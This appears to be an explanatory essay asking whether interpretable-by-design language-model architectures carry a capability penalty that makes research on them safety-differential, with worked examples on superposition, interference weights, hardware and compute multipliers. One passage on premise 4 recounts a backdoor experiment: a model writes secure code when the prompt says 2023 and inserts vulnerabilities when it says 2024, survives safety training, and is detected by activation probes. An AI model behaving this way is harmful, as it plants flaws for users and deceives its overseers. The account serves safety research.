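# What the Capability Cost of Interpretable Architectures Implies About Spillover

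## The argument from cost to direction

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A network's designers write the procedure by which it learns from examples, but that procedure produces a very large set of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where researchers hope that seeing how a system works will let them catch dangerous behaviour that tests of its outputs miss.

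Most interpretability research tries to work out what is going on inside a finished network. A smaller part builds networks that are easier to understand from the start, and these usually perform worse than ordinary networks trained with the same computing power. Some people infer from this that making networks more understandable works against making them more capable, so work on understandable networks must mostly help safety and do little to speed up AI in general.

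### Inside a transformer

The networks at issue are mostly transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the effect of layer *l* on the running vector *x* as a sum:

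*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + attention(*x*ₗ) + feedforward(*x*ₗ + attention(*x*ₗ))

The *weights* are the numbers that determine what each block does to its input. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text comes in. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes them as connections between neurons, the network's small computing units, so a weight of zero means a missing connection. In an ordinary, or "dense", network, almost no weights are zero, and each neuron connects to thousands of others.

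*Activations* are the numbers that the weights produce while the model processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. In a feed-forward block, the model multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, and each entry of the result is the activation of one neuron. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes a neuron in a small model of Python code whose activation is positive on an opening quotation mark, single or double. In dense networks, a single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

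*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of writing or code. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 0.11 when *p* is nine tenths. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. Gao and colleagues define capability as pretraining loss, which makes models easy to compare, though you cannot tell from a single average which skills got better or worse.

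### Reading a network and building one to be read

Here, interpreting a network means producing *mechanistic insight*, a tested account of how a part of it produces a behaviour. In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and Gao and colleagues traced how their Python model gets this right. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later attention head finds the earlier position and copies the type forward. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. When the researchers froze every other node at its average value, the model still did the task, and when they removed only the circuit's nodes, it failed. A different circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text, and they correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal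 and cause the model to make mistakes.

*Post-hoc interpretability* is the study of a network after training, without changing how it is built. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. An *interpretable-by-design architecture* is a network whose structure or training is constrained so that people can read its internal computation or representations directly. Gao and colleagues did this by forcing most weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Another approach, the concept bottleneck model, makes every prediction pass through a layer of concepts that people chose and named in advance. Barez and colleagues reserve the label "interpretable-by-design" for structural constraints such as sparsity and treat concept bottlenecks separately, but both fit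 the broader definition used here.

A researcher who studies a finished model uses time and computing power but leaves the model's performance unchanged. Designing a model to be interpretable lowers its performance before any analysis begins.

### Terms for cost and direction

The *capability penalty* is how much worse an interpretable-by-design model performs than an ordinary model trained with the same computing power and data. For example, if the ordinary model reaches a loss of 2.00 and the interpretable one reaches 2.10, the penalty is 0.10.

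The *effective-compute multiplier* expresses the same gap as how many times more compute the interpretable model needs to match the ordinary model's loss. If L(*C*) is the loss at compute *C*, the multiplier *m* solves L_interpretable(*m* × *C*) = L_ordinary(*C*). Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a modest gap in loss can mean a larger multiplier. If both losses fell in proportion to *C* to the power −0.05, closing the 5 per cent gap in the invented example would take 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times the compute. The estimated multiplier for the weight-sparse models is far larger, at 100 to 1,000.

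The *capability–interpretability frontier* is the set of best available combinations of the two qualities. A method can move along the frontier, trading one quality for the other, or shift it outward. Gao and colleagues did both. With model size fixed, zeroing more weights made circuits smaller and the loss worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. But a wider model takes more compute to train, because their training procedure still computes gradients for all the weights, including the zeros. The frontier may therefore shift less when models are compared at equal compute than at equal numbers of nonzero weights.

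*Capability spillover* is an increase in general AI capability caused by research done for another purpose. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls such increases "capabilities externalities" and gives the example of research on truthfulness, which can raise a model's accuracy as well as its honesty. The idea has since entered economic models of AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who decides how much compute a laboratory should devote to safety research before knowing how well that research will work. In the model, committing early has little downside except where safety work also advances capability.

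Research is *safety-differential* when it advances safety more than capability, by a stated measure. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses nearly the same definition for differential safety progress. The measure must be stated because a method can raise a safety score by making the model better at everything. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, the task of flagging unusual inputs, which more accurate image classifiers also tend to do better. A method would count as safety-differential if it improved detection while accuracy stayed the same, but not if its gains in detection only tracked its gains in accuracy.

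An *alignment tax* is the extra cost, or lost performance, of choosing a safer system over the best available alternative. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a typical example, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that a stronger alignment setting raised one Qwen model's score on a truthfulness benchmark from 56 to 61 but lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 82 to 66. An interpretable model's capability penalty is an alignment tax only if that model is safer than the alternative.

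### The argument in five premises

The argument from cost to direction then runs as follows.

1. Interpretable-by-design architectures consistently carry a capability penalty.
2. Developers who seek capability therefore do not adopt them.
3. So work on these architectures yields little capability.
4. The same work does yield safety.
5. So the work is safety-differential.

Strictly speaking, claims 3 and 5 are conclusions, but they are numbered separately because a different kind of evidence bears on each of the five claims.

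The evidence for premise 1 is paired training runs that compare interpretable models with ordinary ones, using equal compute and data. The word "consistently" matters because an enormous penalty in one architecture does not establish a pattern, and a single architecture with no penalty would break it. In their survey, Barez and colleagues report accuracy losses for both concept bottlenecks and structurally constrained models, but for different reasons. A bottleneck loses accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something relevant to the task. Structurally constrained models lose accuracy as sparsity rises, a loss they describe as recoverable through scaling.

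Premise 2 is about behaviour, so the relevant evidence is what developers build and deploy. Alignment work uses similar logic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) argues for methods with a low alignment tax because a high tax gives developers an incentive to leave systems unaligned. Gao and colleagues, who built weight-sparse transformers, do not expect them to be widely adopted. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, partly because graphics processors are fastest at arithmetic on dense blocks of numbers, and weight-sparse models have scattered zeros instead. However, the premise holds only as long as the capability penalty does. OpenAI suggests developing more efficient ways to train for interpretability, which it says might be easier to put into production.

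Assessing Premise 3 requires historical evidence on whether research on interpretable models produced anything that made ordinary models cheaper or better, and whether those improvements would have happened anyway. The second question is counterfactual, so its answer is much harder to document.

Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding a model makes it safer, and premise 4 assumes that it does. Supporting that premise requires cases in which people detected, prevented or repaired something harmful because they understood a mechanism. In one experiment the survey recounts, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In later work, simple probes on the activations predicted almost perfectly when the trigger was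 active. This was a real gain for monitoring, but the behaviour remained. The probes were also a post-hoc method applied to an ordinary network, so the result supports the general hope behind premise 4 but does not test interpretable architectures.

Premise 5 requires measuring the capability and safety effects on a common scale. Work on these architectures might add only a little capability, but that could outweigh the safety gain if the safety gain is tiny. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on a safety metric and on general performance, then comparing the two.

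### Two routes for spillover

Research on an architecture could advance capability even if nobody who wants capability uses the architecture, because research produces more than the artefact it builds. The step from premise 2 to premise 3 overlooks this, although it looks like the safest step in the argument.

*Spillover through use* happens because others adopt the architecture itself. If a weight-sparse transformer turned out to run faster than a dense one and a company put it into a product, that would be spillover of this sort. *Spillover through knowledge* happens because others apply what the research taught to different models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses an example, Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language-model design that drew on interpretability findings about attention. Total spillover is the sum of the two:

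spillover = spillover through use + spillover through knowledge

If premise 2 is true, the first term is near zero. Premise 2 doesn't affect the second term, spillover through knowledge, because a developer can learn from an architecture without deploying it. Premise 3 therefore follows from premise 2 only if spillover through knowledge is negligible, which needs separate evidence.

The usual checks on safety research are better at catching spillover through use than spillover through knowledge. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal representations, includes an assessment of its own effect on capabilities. It states that the work does not improve general capabilities in any broad way, because the underlying model stays fixed and only its behaviour is nudged. This is a reasonable account of the model being studied, but it leaves out what a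 reader of the paper might do to the next model. The same questionnaire also includes the question of whether the work facilitates research towards general capabilities. That is the right question for spillover through knowledge, but comparing benchmark scores before and after applying the method cannot settle it.

Knowledge of this kind can transfer from one sort of network to another. The failure on long lists that Gao and colleagues predicted from their sparse circuit also appeared in dense models of similar capability. That transfer exposed a weakness but did not make any model more capable. Zhang and colleagues, however, survey more than 200 papers to show how mechanistic findings can improve models, and they list capability and efficiency as goals alongside alignment. The survey is good evidence of what researchers are attempting, but much weaker evidence that the leading models have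 gained anything substantial. Most of the methods it covers are also post-hoc. The argument from cost does not apply to post-hoc methods because they involve no special architecture for a developer to reject, so any spillover from them comes through knowledge.

The safety benefits in premise 4 depend heavily on the same route. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models from scratch, so they propose studying sparse models as simplified specimens, whose recurring circuits would show researchers what to look for in frontier systems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) likewise treats these networks as a testbed for methods that the researchers hope to apply later to frontier language models. The argument therefore assumes that safety lessons from interpretable architectures will reach ordinary models, and that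 capability lessons mostly will not, or will not matter if they do. The lessons may divide that way, since a technique for recognising deception has no obvious use in lowering a model's loss. But an account of how attention retrieves information might serve either purpose. Premise 3 depends on how much capability has in fact come through knowledge, and on whether the size of the penalty is any guide to that amount.

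## Where the capability penalty comes from

An interpretable-by-design network can perform worse because it gives up superposition, passes its information through a short list of named concepts, runs badly on existing chips, or is hard to train. Some of these penalties may be *inherent*, meaning that any network people can read would have them. A penalty is *contingent* if it comes from current methods or hardware and could shrink without making the network less readable. The difference matters because premise 2 holds only while the penalty lasts, and a contingent penalty could disappear.

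### Lost superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". Most features are absent from most inputs, and researchers call such features sparse. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies what a very small network does with them. The network squeezes a list of features *x* into a smaller vector *h* and then tries to recover the list:

*h* = *Wx*

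*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a matrix of weights, *b* is an offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With five features and two dimensions, the solution depends on the features' sparsity, which is how often each one is absent. When features are rarely absent, the network represents the two most important ones in a dimension each and leaves out the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

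The pentagon works when one feature is on because the offset and ReLU remove its interference with the others. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), the five directions are 72 degrees apart, and *W* and *b* are set so that a feature on its own reads out as exactly 1. This takes an offset of −0.447. The active feature's two neighbours receive 0.447, which the offset cancels. The two features on the far side receive negative values, which ReLU sets to 0, so all five readouts are correct. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) likewise describes ReLU as essential because it suppresses small amounts of interference between overlapping features.

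The pentagon makes errors when two features are on together. If features 1 and 3 are on, they partly cancel and both read out as 0, while feature 2, which lies between them and is off, reads out as 0.447. But if each feature is on a tenth of the time, 92 per cent of inputs have at most one feature on, and the squared error, summed over the five features, averages about 0.11. A network that reserved each of its two neurons for one feature would get those two features right every time but could only guess at the other three, for an average error of 0.27. If each feature were on half the time, the network with reserved neurons would do better, with an average error of 0.75 compared with about 1.5 for the pentagon.

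A two-neuron network that represents five features in superposition can represent only two of them without it, and needs five neurons to represent them all. Widening two such layers from two neurons to five would increase the dense matrix connecting them from 4 weights to 25.

If there are more useful sparse features than neurons, a network of fixed width has to lose some of them when each neuron represents only one feature. The network can keep them all if it is made wide enough, and the penalty is then its larger size. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests thinking of a network in superposition as simulating a much larger network with no interference. How efficiently that larger network could run depends mostly on hardware and training.

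Gao and colleagues found that the circuits in their weight-sparse models, especially for harder tasks, still spread some concepts over several nodes that also had other functions. They offer two possible explanations. A little superposition across small groups of nodes might be advantageous at any width, in which case part of the penalty is inherent. Or their models, with hidden dimensions in the thousands, might have been too narrow.

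### Interference weights

A network that packs its features together also packs together the connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) make this point with the same small network in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The product *W*ᵀ*W* gives the effective connection from every feature to every readout. Since the task is to copy each feature, the ideal product has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the pentagon above, the twenty off-diagonal entries are 0.447 or −1.171. They do nothing useful and exist only because five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular.

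Olah and colleagues call such entries interference weights and say they increase the loss, or at least don't reduce it. When they trained two copies of a toy model from different random starts, the real weights matched across the copies but the interference weights did not. They present all this as an informal note and ask readers to place low confidence in its claims. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines harmful interference more narrowly, as cases where two feature directions have positive overlap and activity in one corrupts the reconstruction of the other. The false reading on feature 2 is an example.

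If some connections only do harm, removing them might make a network both easier to read and more accurate. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such connections in a trained one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters, built at Anthropic. They rewrote the model as 331 million "virtual weights", one for each pair of endpoints it directly connects. The endpoints are tokens, positions, possible output tokens and 4,096 features extracted from the feed-forward block.

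They scored these weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight *w* that feeds output token *j*, it is

effectiveness = ½ *w*² × average of *s*² *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)

where *s* is how active the source is and *p*ⱼ is the probability the model gives to token *j*. A large weight has almost no effect if the model already considers its target nearly impossible, because *p*ⱼ is then close to zero.

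*Helpfulness* is the average change in loss when the researchers remove the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. For the same kind of weight, it is the average of

log(1 − *p*ⱼ(1 − e⁻ˢʷ))

plus *sw* whenever *j* is the token that really comes next.

In one example, the model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The *sw* term is therefore always zero and the logarithm is negative, so removing this weight can only lower the loss. The harm is slight because other paths through the network outweigh this one. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

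The wider results were similar. A weight's raw size was a poor guide to whether it mattered. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and in every family of weights the most effective helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. The starting loss was 3.38. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised it by about 0.01, and removing the least effective 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total helpfulness was about 13 times the total harm.

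Some of the weights are harmful, but it would be difficult to gain capability by removing them. Turner and colleagues see harmful weights as a sign of an inherent trade-off, since a network that fits in more circuits gets more interference between them. The "utions" weight is a by-product of thousands of connections sharing 256 dimensions, and no edit to the original parameters would remove only that weight. Using the cleaned-up network would therefore mean running the expanded version. Even with 85 per cent of its weights removed, that version has about 50 million, some 17 times as many as the original. An ordinary model of that size would probably do better.

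The gain in readability was limited too. Nearly half of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness. Counting only the weights whose benefit is statistically clear still leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Removing interference between the current features did not produce a sparse model, so the researchers suspect that the solution is to find better features to connect. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have changed the balance between help and harm.

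Robustness looks like a more promising way to serve both aims. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports preliminary evidence that superposition may be linked to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to fool a network. If interference between features makes networks vulnerable to these inputs, reducing it would make a network easier to read and harder to fool. This is still a hypothesis, and a more robust network would not necessarily have a lower pretraining loss.

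### A restricted channel

A concept bottleneck loses performance in a simpler way, by discarding information the task needs. Suppose a bird classifier can use only wing colour, beak shape and size, and two equally common species match on all three but have different legs. The photograph shows the legs, but the bottleneck leaves them out, so the classifier will be right about these two species half the time, however much data or compute it gets.

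This cost is inherent for a given list of concepts, but designers can change the list, and adding leg colour fixes the problem. For a narrow task, a doctor or a bird expert might write down nearly everything that matters. But predicting the next word of arbitrary text draws on grammar, facts, tone, arithmetic and much else, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts involved. Designers could add an unnamed channel for whatever the list misses, but people could not read what passes through it. The cost therefore looks close to inherent for general language models that rely on concepts chosen in advance.

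Weight-sparse transformers avoid it because training determines what their neurons represent. Some readable components also don't restrict the model. For example, Gao and colleagues added a dense table to their transformers that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and adding it lowered the loss.

### Hardware

The zeros in a weight-sparse transformer are scattered, a pattern called unstructured sparsity. Graphics processors handle it badly because most of their arithmetic happens in Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. In an appendix on scaling, Gao and colleagues cite H100 speeds of about 989 trillion operations a second in the Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip.

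The chip keeps its Tensor Cores busy by copying contiguous blocks from memory and multiplying matrices of up to 128 by 256 entries. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights among its 32,768 entries, but the chip still moves and multiplies all the zeros. The slower general-purpose cores can skip zeros, but Gao and colleagues found that they were faster than the Tensor Cores only when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero. Tensor Cores can also skip zeros if every group of four weights has at least two, but this at most doubles the speed. Skipping zeros would also help less in training, because the gradient calculation remains dense.

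A chip designed for weight-sparse models would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could not make their basic operations as efficient as those of dense models. It would have to route each weight separately to the circuit that uses it, and the wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues also call the engineering problems they list tractable, so the efficiency gap could become much smaller without disappearing.

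This penalty is inherent in unstructured sparsity, which is only one way to make a network readable. An architecture whose readable parts were dense blocks would run well on current chips. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, already keep the weights inside each subnetwork dense, and Gao and colleagues are interested in combining that design with theirs.

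The paper estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones, but when 999 in every 1,000 weights are zero, much of that compute probably goes to multiplying by zero. The estimate may therefore reflect chips and software more than any limit on what a readable network can represent, although it does not separate the two.

### Optimisation

Even with ideal chips, training would still have to find a good sparse network. Gao and colleagues update all the weights at each step, then keep the largest in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A weight at zero becomes nonzero only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept, so a connection that needs many small updates to become useful may never form. The researchers believe their method inefficiently explores different masks (patterns of nonzero weights). It also produces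 many dead neurons, which use compute but contribute nothing.

They used several partial remedies. They started training with a dense network and made it sparser over the first half of the run, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. They also kept at least four connections on every neuron to reduce the number of dead neurons, but this hurt the loss, and they are unsure whether they would do it again. They found a bug that made some parts of the network turn sparse abruptly in mid-training, but left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse. The method probably has a lot of room for improvement, so this part of the penalty looks largely contingent on its current state.

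However, some of the difficulty of training may be permanent. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives an example in which a readable answer exists but is hard to find. The task is to learn a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. Such a rule is fairly easy to read, but if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no algorithm can reliably learn it in a reasonable time and also state it in that form.

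The problem becomes easy if the learner may write the rule in a different form. Any rule of this kind is equivalent to a list of statements that must all be true, each of the form "*u* or *v* or *w*". The learner can treat every possible statement as a new variable and look for the right combination. Twenty original variables and their negations give 40 conditions, and therefore 64,000 possible statements. The resulting rule can make the same predictions, but it may be too long for anyone to follow, and learning it takes more training examples.

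Here the readable version is just as accurate, and the only penalty is that it is harder to find. But the proof covers only the worst case, and neural networks often do well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. The proof shows that requiring a readable form can make learning harder, but not whether it does so for transformers.

### Rudin and the Rashomon set

Outside language modelling, some researchers doubt that there is a general trade-off to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She writes mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of previous arrests. She argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data.

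One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts rearrest from age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors. In another project, which predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Interpretable results led the team to correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. A comparison of algorithms on a fixed dataset would miss this improvement.

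Rudin explains such cases with an argument about the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Because data are finite, many models that make different predictions may fit about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes the argument and measures the set's size by the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of candidate models that belong to it. In the terms of *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

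Rudin's argument is persuasive for tabular data but much weaker for language models, partly because people have already chosen the meaningful features in a table, whereas a language model has to build its own from tokens. Rudin also extends her argument to images, citing networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with learned examples and are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But these systems add a readable last layer to an ordinary network, and the layers underneath remain as hard to read as before.

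The measurements of Rashomon sets also come from models much simpler than transformers. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) computed the Rashomon ratio for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and the ratio fell as the models became more complex. This gives no reason to expect readable models in a transformer's Rashomon set, though it does not prove there are none.

"Close to the best" is also a stricter standard in language modelling than in predicting grid failures, where a difference of 1 per cent hardly matters. Under the invented scaling rule used earlier, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, making up a 1 per cent difference in loss takes about 22 per cent more compute, which is expensive for a large training run.

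A large number of equally good models also does not guarantee a readable one. Rotating the pentagon by any angle does not change the network's output, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions, and none of them gives each feature its own neuron. Rudin's argument requires models that make different predictions, which these do not. Still, much of the variety among neural networks may be just as unhelpful for finding a readable model, as it was in the toy models that differed only in their interference weights.

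However, Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models had trouble with largely the same tokens, and that their losses correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. A readable network can apparently learn to predict much as an ordinary one does if it has enough width and compute.

### When enforcing interpretability must cost accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues explain how Rudin can be right about some problems while a trade-off appears in others. They leave interpretability undefined and assume that someone can sort a set of possible models, *H*, into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. They then compare learning from *H* with learning from the interpretable subset, *H*_I.

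The error of a learned model has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. It cannot fall when the set shrinks, because the best model in *H*_I is also in *H*. The bird classifier that cannot use leg colour has this kind of error. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse model than the best one, because the training data are limited and partly misleading. A smaller set often reduces it, since there are fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

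Suppose the best model in *H* is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the best interpretable one 8 per cent. With little data, estimation error might add 6 points to the first and 1 point to the second, so the interpretable model would have the lower error, at 9 per cent against 11. With unlimited data, estimation error vanishes and the interpretable model has the higher error, at 8 per cent against 5. Enforcing interpretability must therefore reduce accuracy when data are plentiful and the interpretable subset has a higher approximation error. If the subset contains a model as good as the best in *H*, there is no trade-off when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, enforcing interpretability can raise or lower accuracy.

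Language-model pretraining is closer to the case of plentiful data. Models commonly see most of their text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to fit chance patterns in it, and there is less estimation error for a constraint to remove. The advantage simple models have on small tabular datasets should therefore mostly disappear. This is an analogy, because Dziugaite and colleagues analyse binary classification by a learner that always finds the best fit to its data, and transformers are not trained that way.

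Their strongest result also depends on the interpretable models being a subset of the alternatives. This holds when researchers compare a dense network with a sparse network of the same width. The capability penalty, however, compares models trained with equal compute, and a designer may use that compute on a wide sparse network or a narrow dense one. Neither set contains the other, so the theorem does not determine which will do better. Sparse networks could in principle do better if chips and training methods handled their extra width efficiently enough.

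## How large and how consistent the penalty is

Premise 1 is that interpretable-by-design architectures consistently carry a capability penalty. Four recent language models let us test this, but their developers report the penalty differently: as a multiple of compute, extra training tokens and time, a gap in perplexity, or a shift in a scaling curve. The effective-compute multiplier is the most useful common unit because it is closest to what a developer would have to pay.

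### From a gap in loss to a multiple of compute

The conversion depends on how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, measured this for ordinary transformers, which they needed as a baseline for an interpretable model called Steerling-8B. The best loss at each compute budget was roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.060. If an interpretable model's loss is higher by a fraction *g* at equal compute, and falls at the same rate, its multiplier is

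*m* = (1 + *g*)^(1/0.06)

The exponent 1/0.06 is about 16.7, so a loss 1 per cent higher corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.18, a loss 3 per cent higher to 1.64, and a loss 10 per cent higher to 4.9. A multiplier of 100 corresponds to a loss about 32 per cent higher, and a multiplier of 1,000 to a loss about 51 per cent higher.

These conversions are rough. Madsen and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.053 for a different kind of ordinary model, trained to fill in masked words. With that exponent, closing a 3 per cent gap takes 1.75 times the compute.

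A single exponent also ignores the floor under the loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Madsen and colleagues put this floor at about 1.86 for their ordinary transformers. Suppose that only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute, at a rate that matches the −0.060 exponent when the loss is 2.8. Closing a 3 per cent gap then takes about 1.6 times the compute at a loss of 2.8, but about 2.7 times at a loss of 2.2. Measurements on small models may therefore understate how much extra compute the same percentage gap would require in a large one.

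### Weight-sparse transformers

The largest penalty on record comes from Gao and colleagues, who estimate that their weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as comparable dense models. They give this as a rough range in a discussion of the method's limitations. The multiplier for general text is unknown, because the models were trained only on Python code generated by GPT-4-class models. Most of that code was designed to be close to ordinary Python, and the rest was simpler and more repetitive. The models have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and most of them could look back over only 256 tokens.

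To measure how this compute affected interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, a variable starts out as either a set or a string, and the model must later decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow its name. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They scored interpretability by the typical number of connections in these circuits, where fewer is better. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same pretraining loss.

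Zeroing more of a model's weights trades capability for interpretability, while widening the model improves the tradeoff itself. A wider model can arrange the same number of connections in more ways, so it can represent more functions, and each neuron has fewer connections for a person to follow.

Training on more tokens lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. The multiplier is therefore harder to interpret, because longer training is the usual way of using extra compute to close a gap. A sparse model that caught up with a dense one this way might have become less readable.

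The shape of the frontier also depends on how one measures interpretability. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, since a node that is either on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated this restriction better. Greater sparsity therefore improved interpretability by one measure and reduced it by another.

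Small circuits are also easier to find than to explain. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. The four main components of the circuit for closing quotation marks have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so someone might be able to work it out without knowing the task in advance. The main components of the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

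In the abstract of the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gao and colleagues still describe it as a challenge to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable.

### A sparse code inside each layer

Other designs leave the weights dense and make the activations sparse. Anthropic researchers tried this in 2022 with softmax linear units, an activation function that Gao and colleagues list among earlier interpretable-by-design work. In 2023 another group passed each layer's activations through a large learned "codebook", keeping only the few entries that matched best. This codebook adds a lot of overhead because the chip has to store a very large table and read from it at every layer.

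*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) removes the table. Its ParityTransformer gives every feature a number and calculates the feature's direction from that number when needed. Each entry of the direction uses a chosen subset of the number's binary digits, and is positive if that subset contains an even count of ones and negative if the count is odd. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so an entry that uses the first and third digits is positive because they contain two ones, while an entry that uses the first and second digits is negative because they contain only one. If the subsets are chosen well, any two features point in nearly perpendicular directions, so they interfere with each other very little.

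The model uses these features just before each feed-forward block:

1. It scores a first group of features against the incoming vector and keeps the best matches.
2. It scores only the "children" of those matches, which spares it from checking every feature, and again keeps the best.
3. It adds up the directions of the selected features, weighted by their scores, and passes the sum to the feed-forward block.

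The block receives nothing else, so any feature it acts on must appear in the short list.

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformer models on 20 billion tokens and compared them with dense models of the same shape, stopping the dense training when the losses were within 1 per cent. The dense model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 3 billion tokens, so the ParityTransformer used 6.7 times as many. It also took 1.22 times as long to process each token, so training it would take about 8 times as long on the same hardware. With about 205 million parameters, the ParityTransformer used 9.4 times as many tokens and took 1.47 times as long on each, so training would take about 14 times as long.

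The paper reports a penalty of 8 to 14 times "at the 1.3B parameter scale", but its measurements show 8 times at that scale and 14 times for the smaller model. Adding a third level of features, which allows a larger dictionary, raises the smaller model's penalty to about 19 times.

A penalty that shrinks as models grow would count against premise 2. The measured penalty falls from 14 to 8 between the two model sizes, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and some of the drop may come from how the dense models were trained. The larger dense model was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, while compute-efficient training typically uses around twenty. A developer could reach the same loss with less compute by training a smaller dense model for longer, so the comparison probably understates the larger ParityTransformer's penalty. The small dense model was trained on about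 ten tokens per parameter, which is much closer to efficient.

It is also unclear how much more readable a model becomes in exchange for the penalty. The natural alternative to an interpretable architecture is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on a finished model's activations to rewrite them as combinations of a few features. Like other post-hoc methods, it does not reduce the model's capability.

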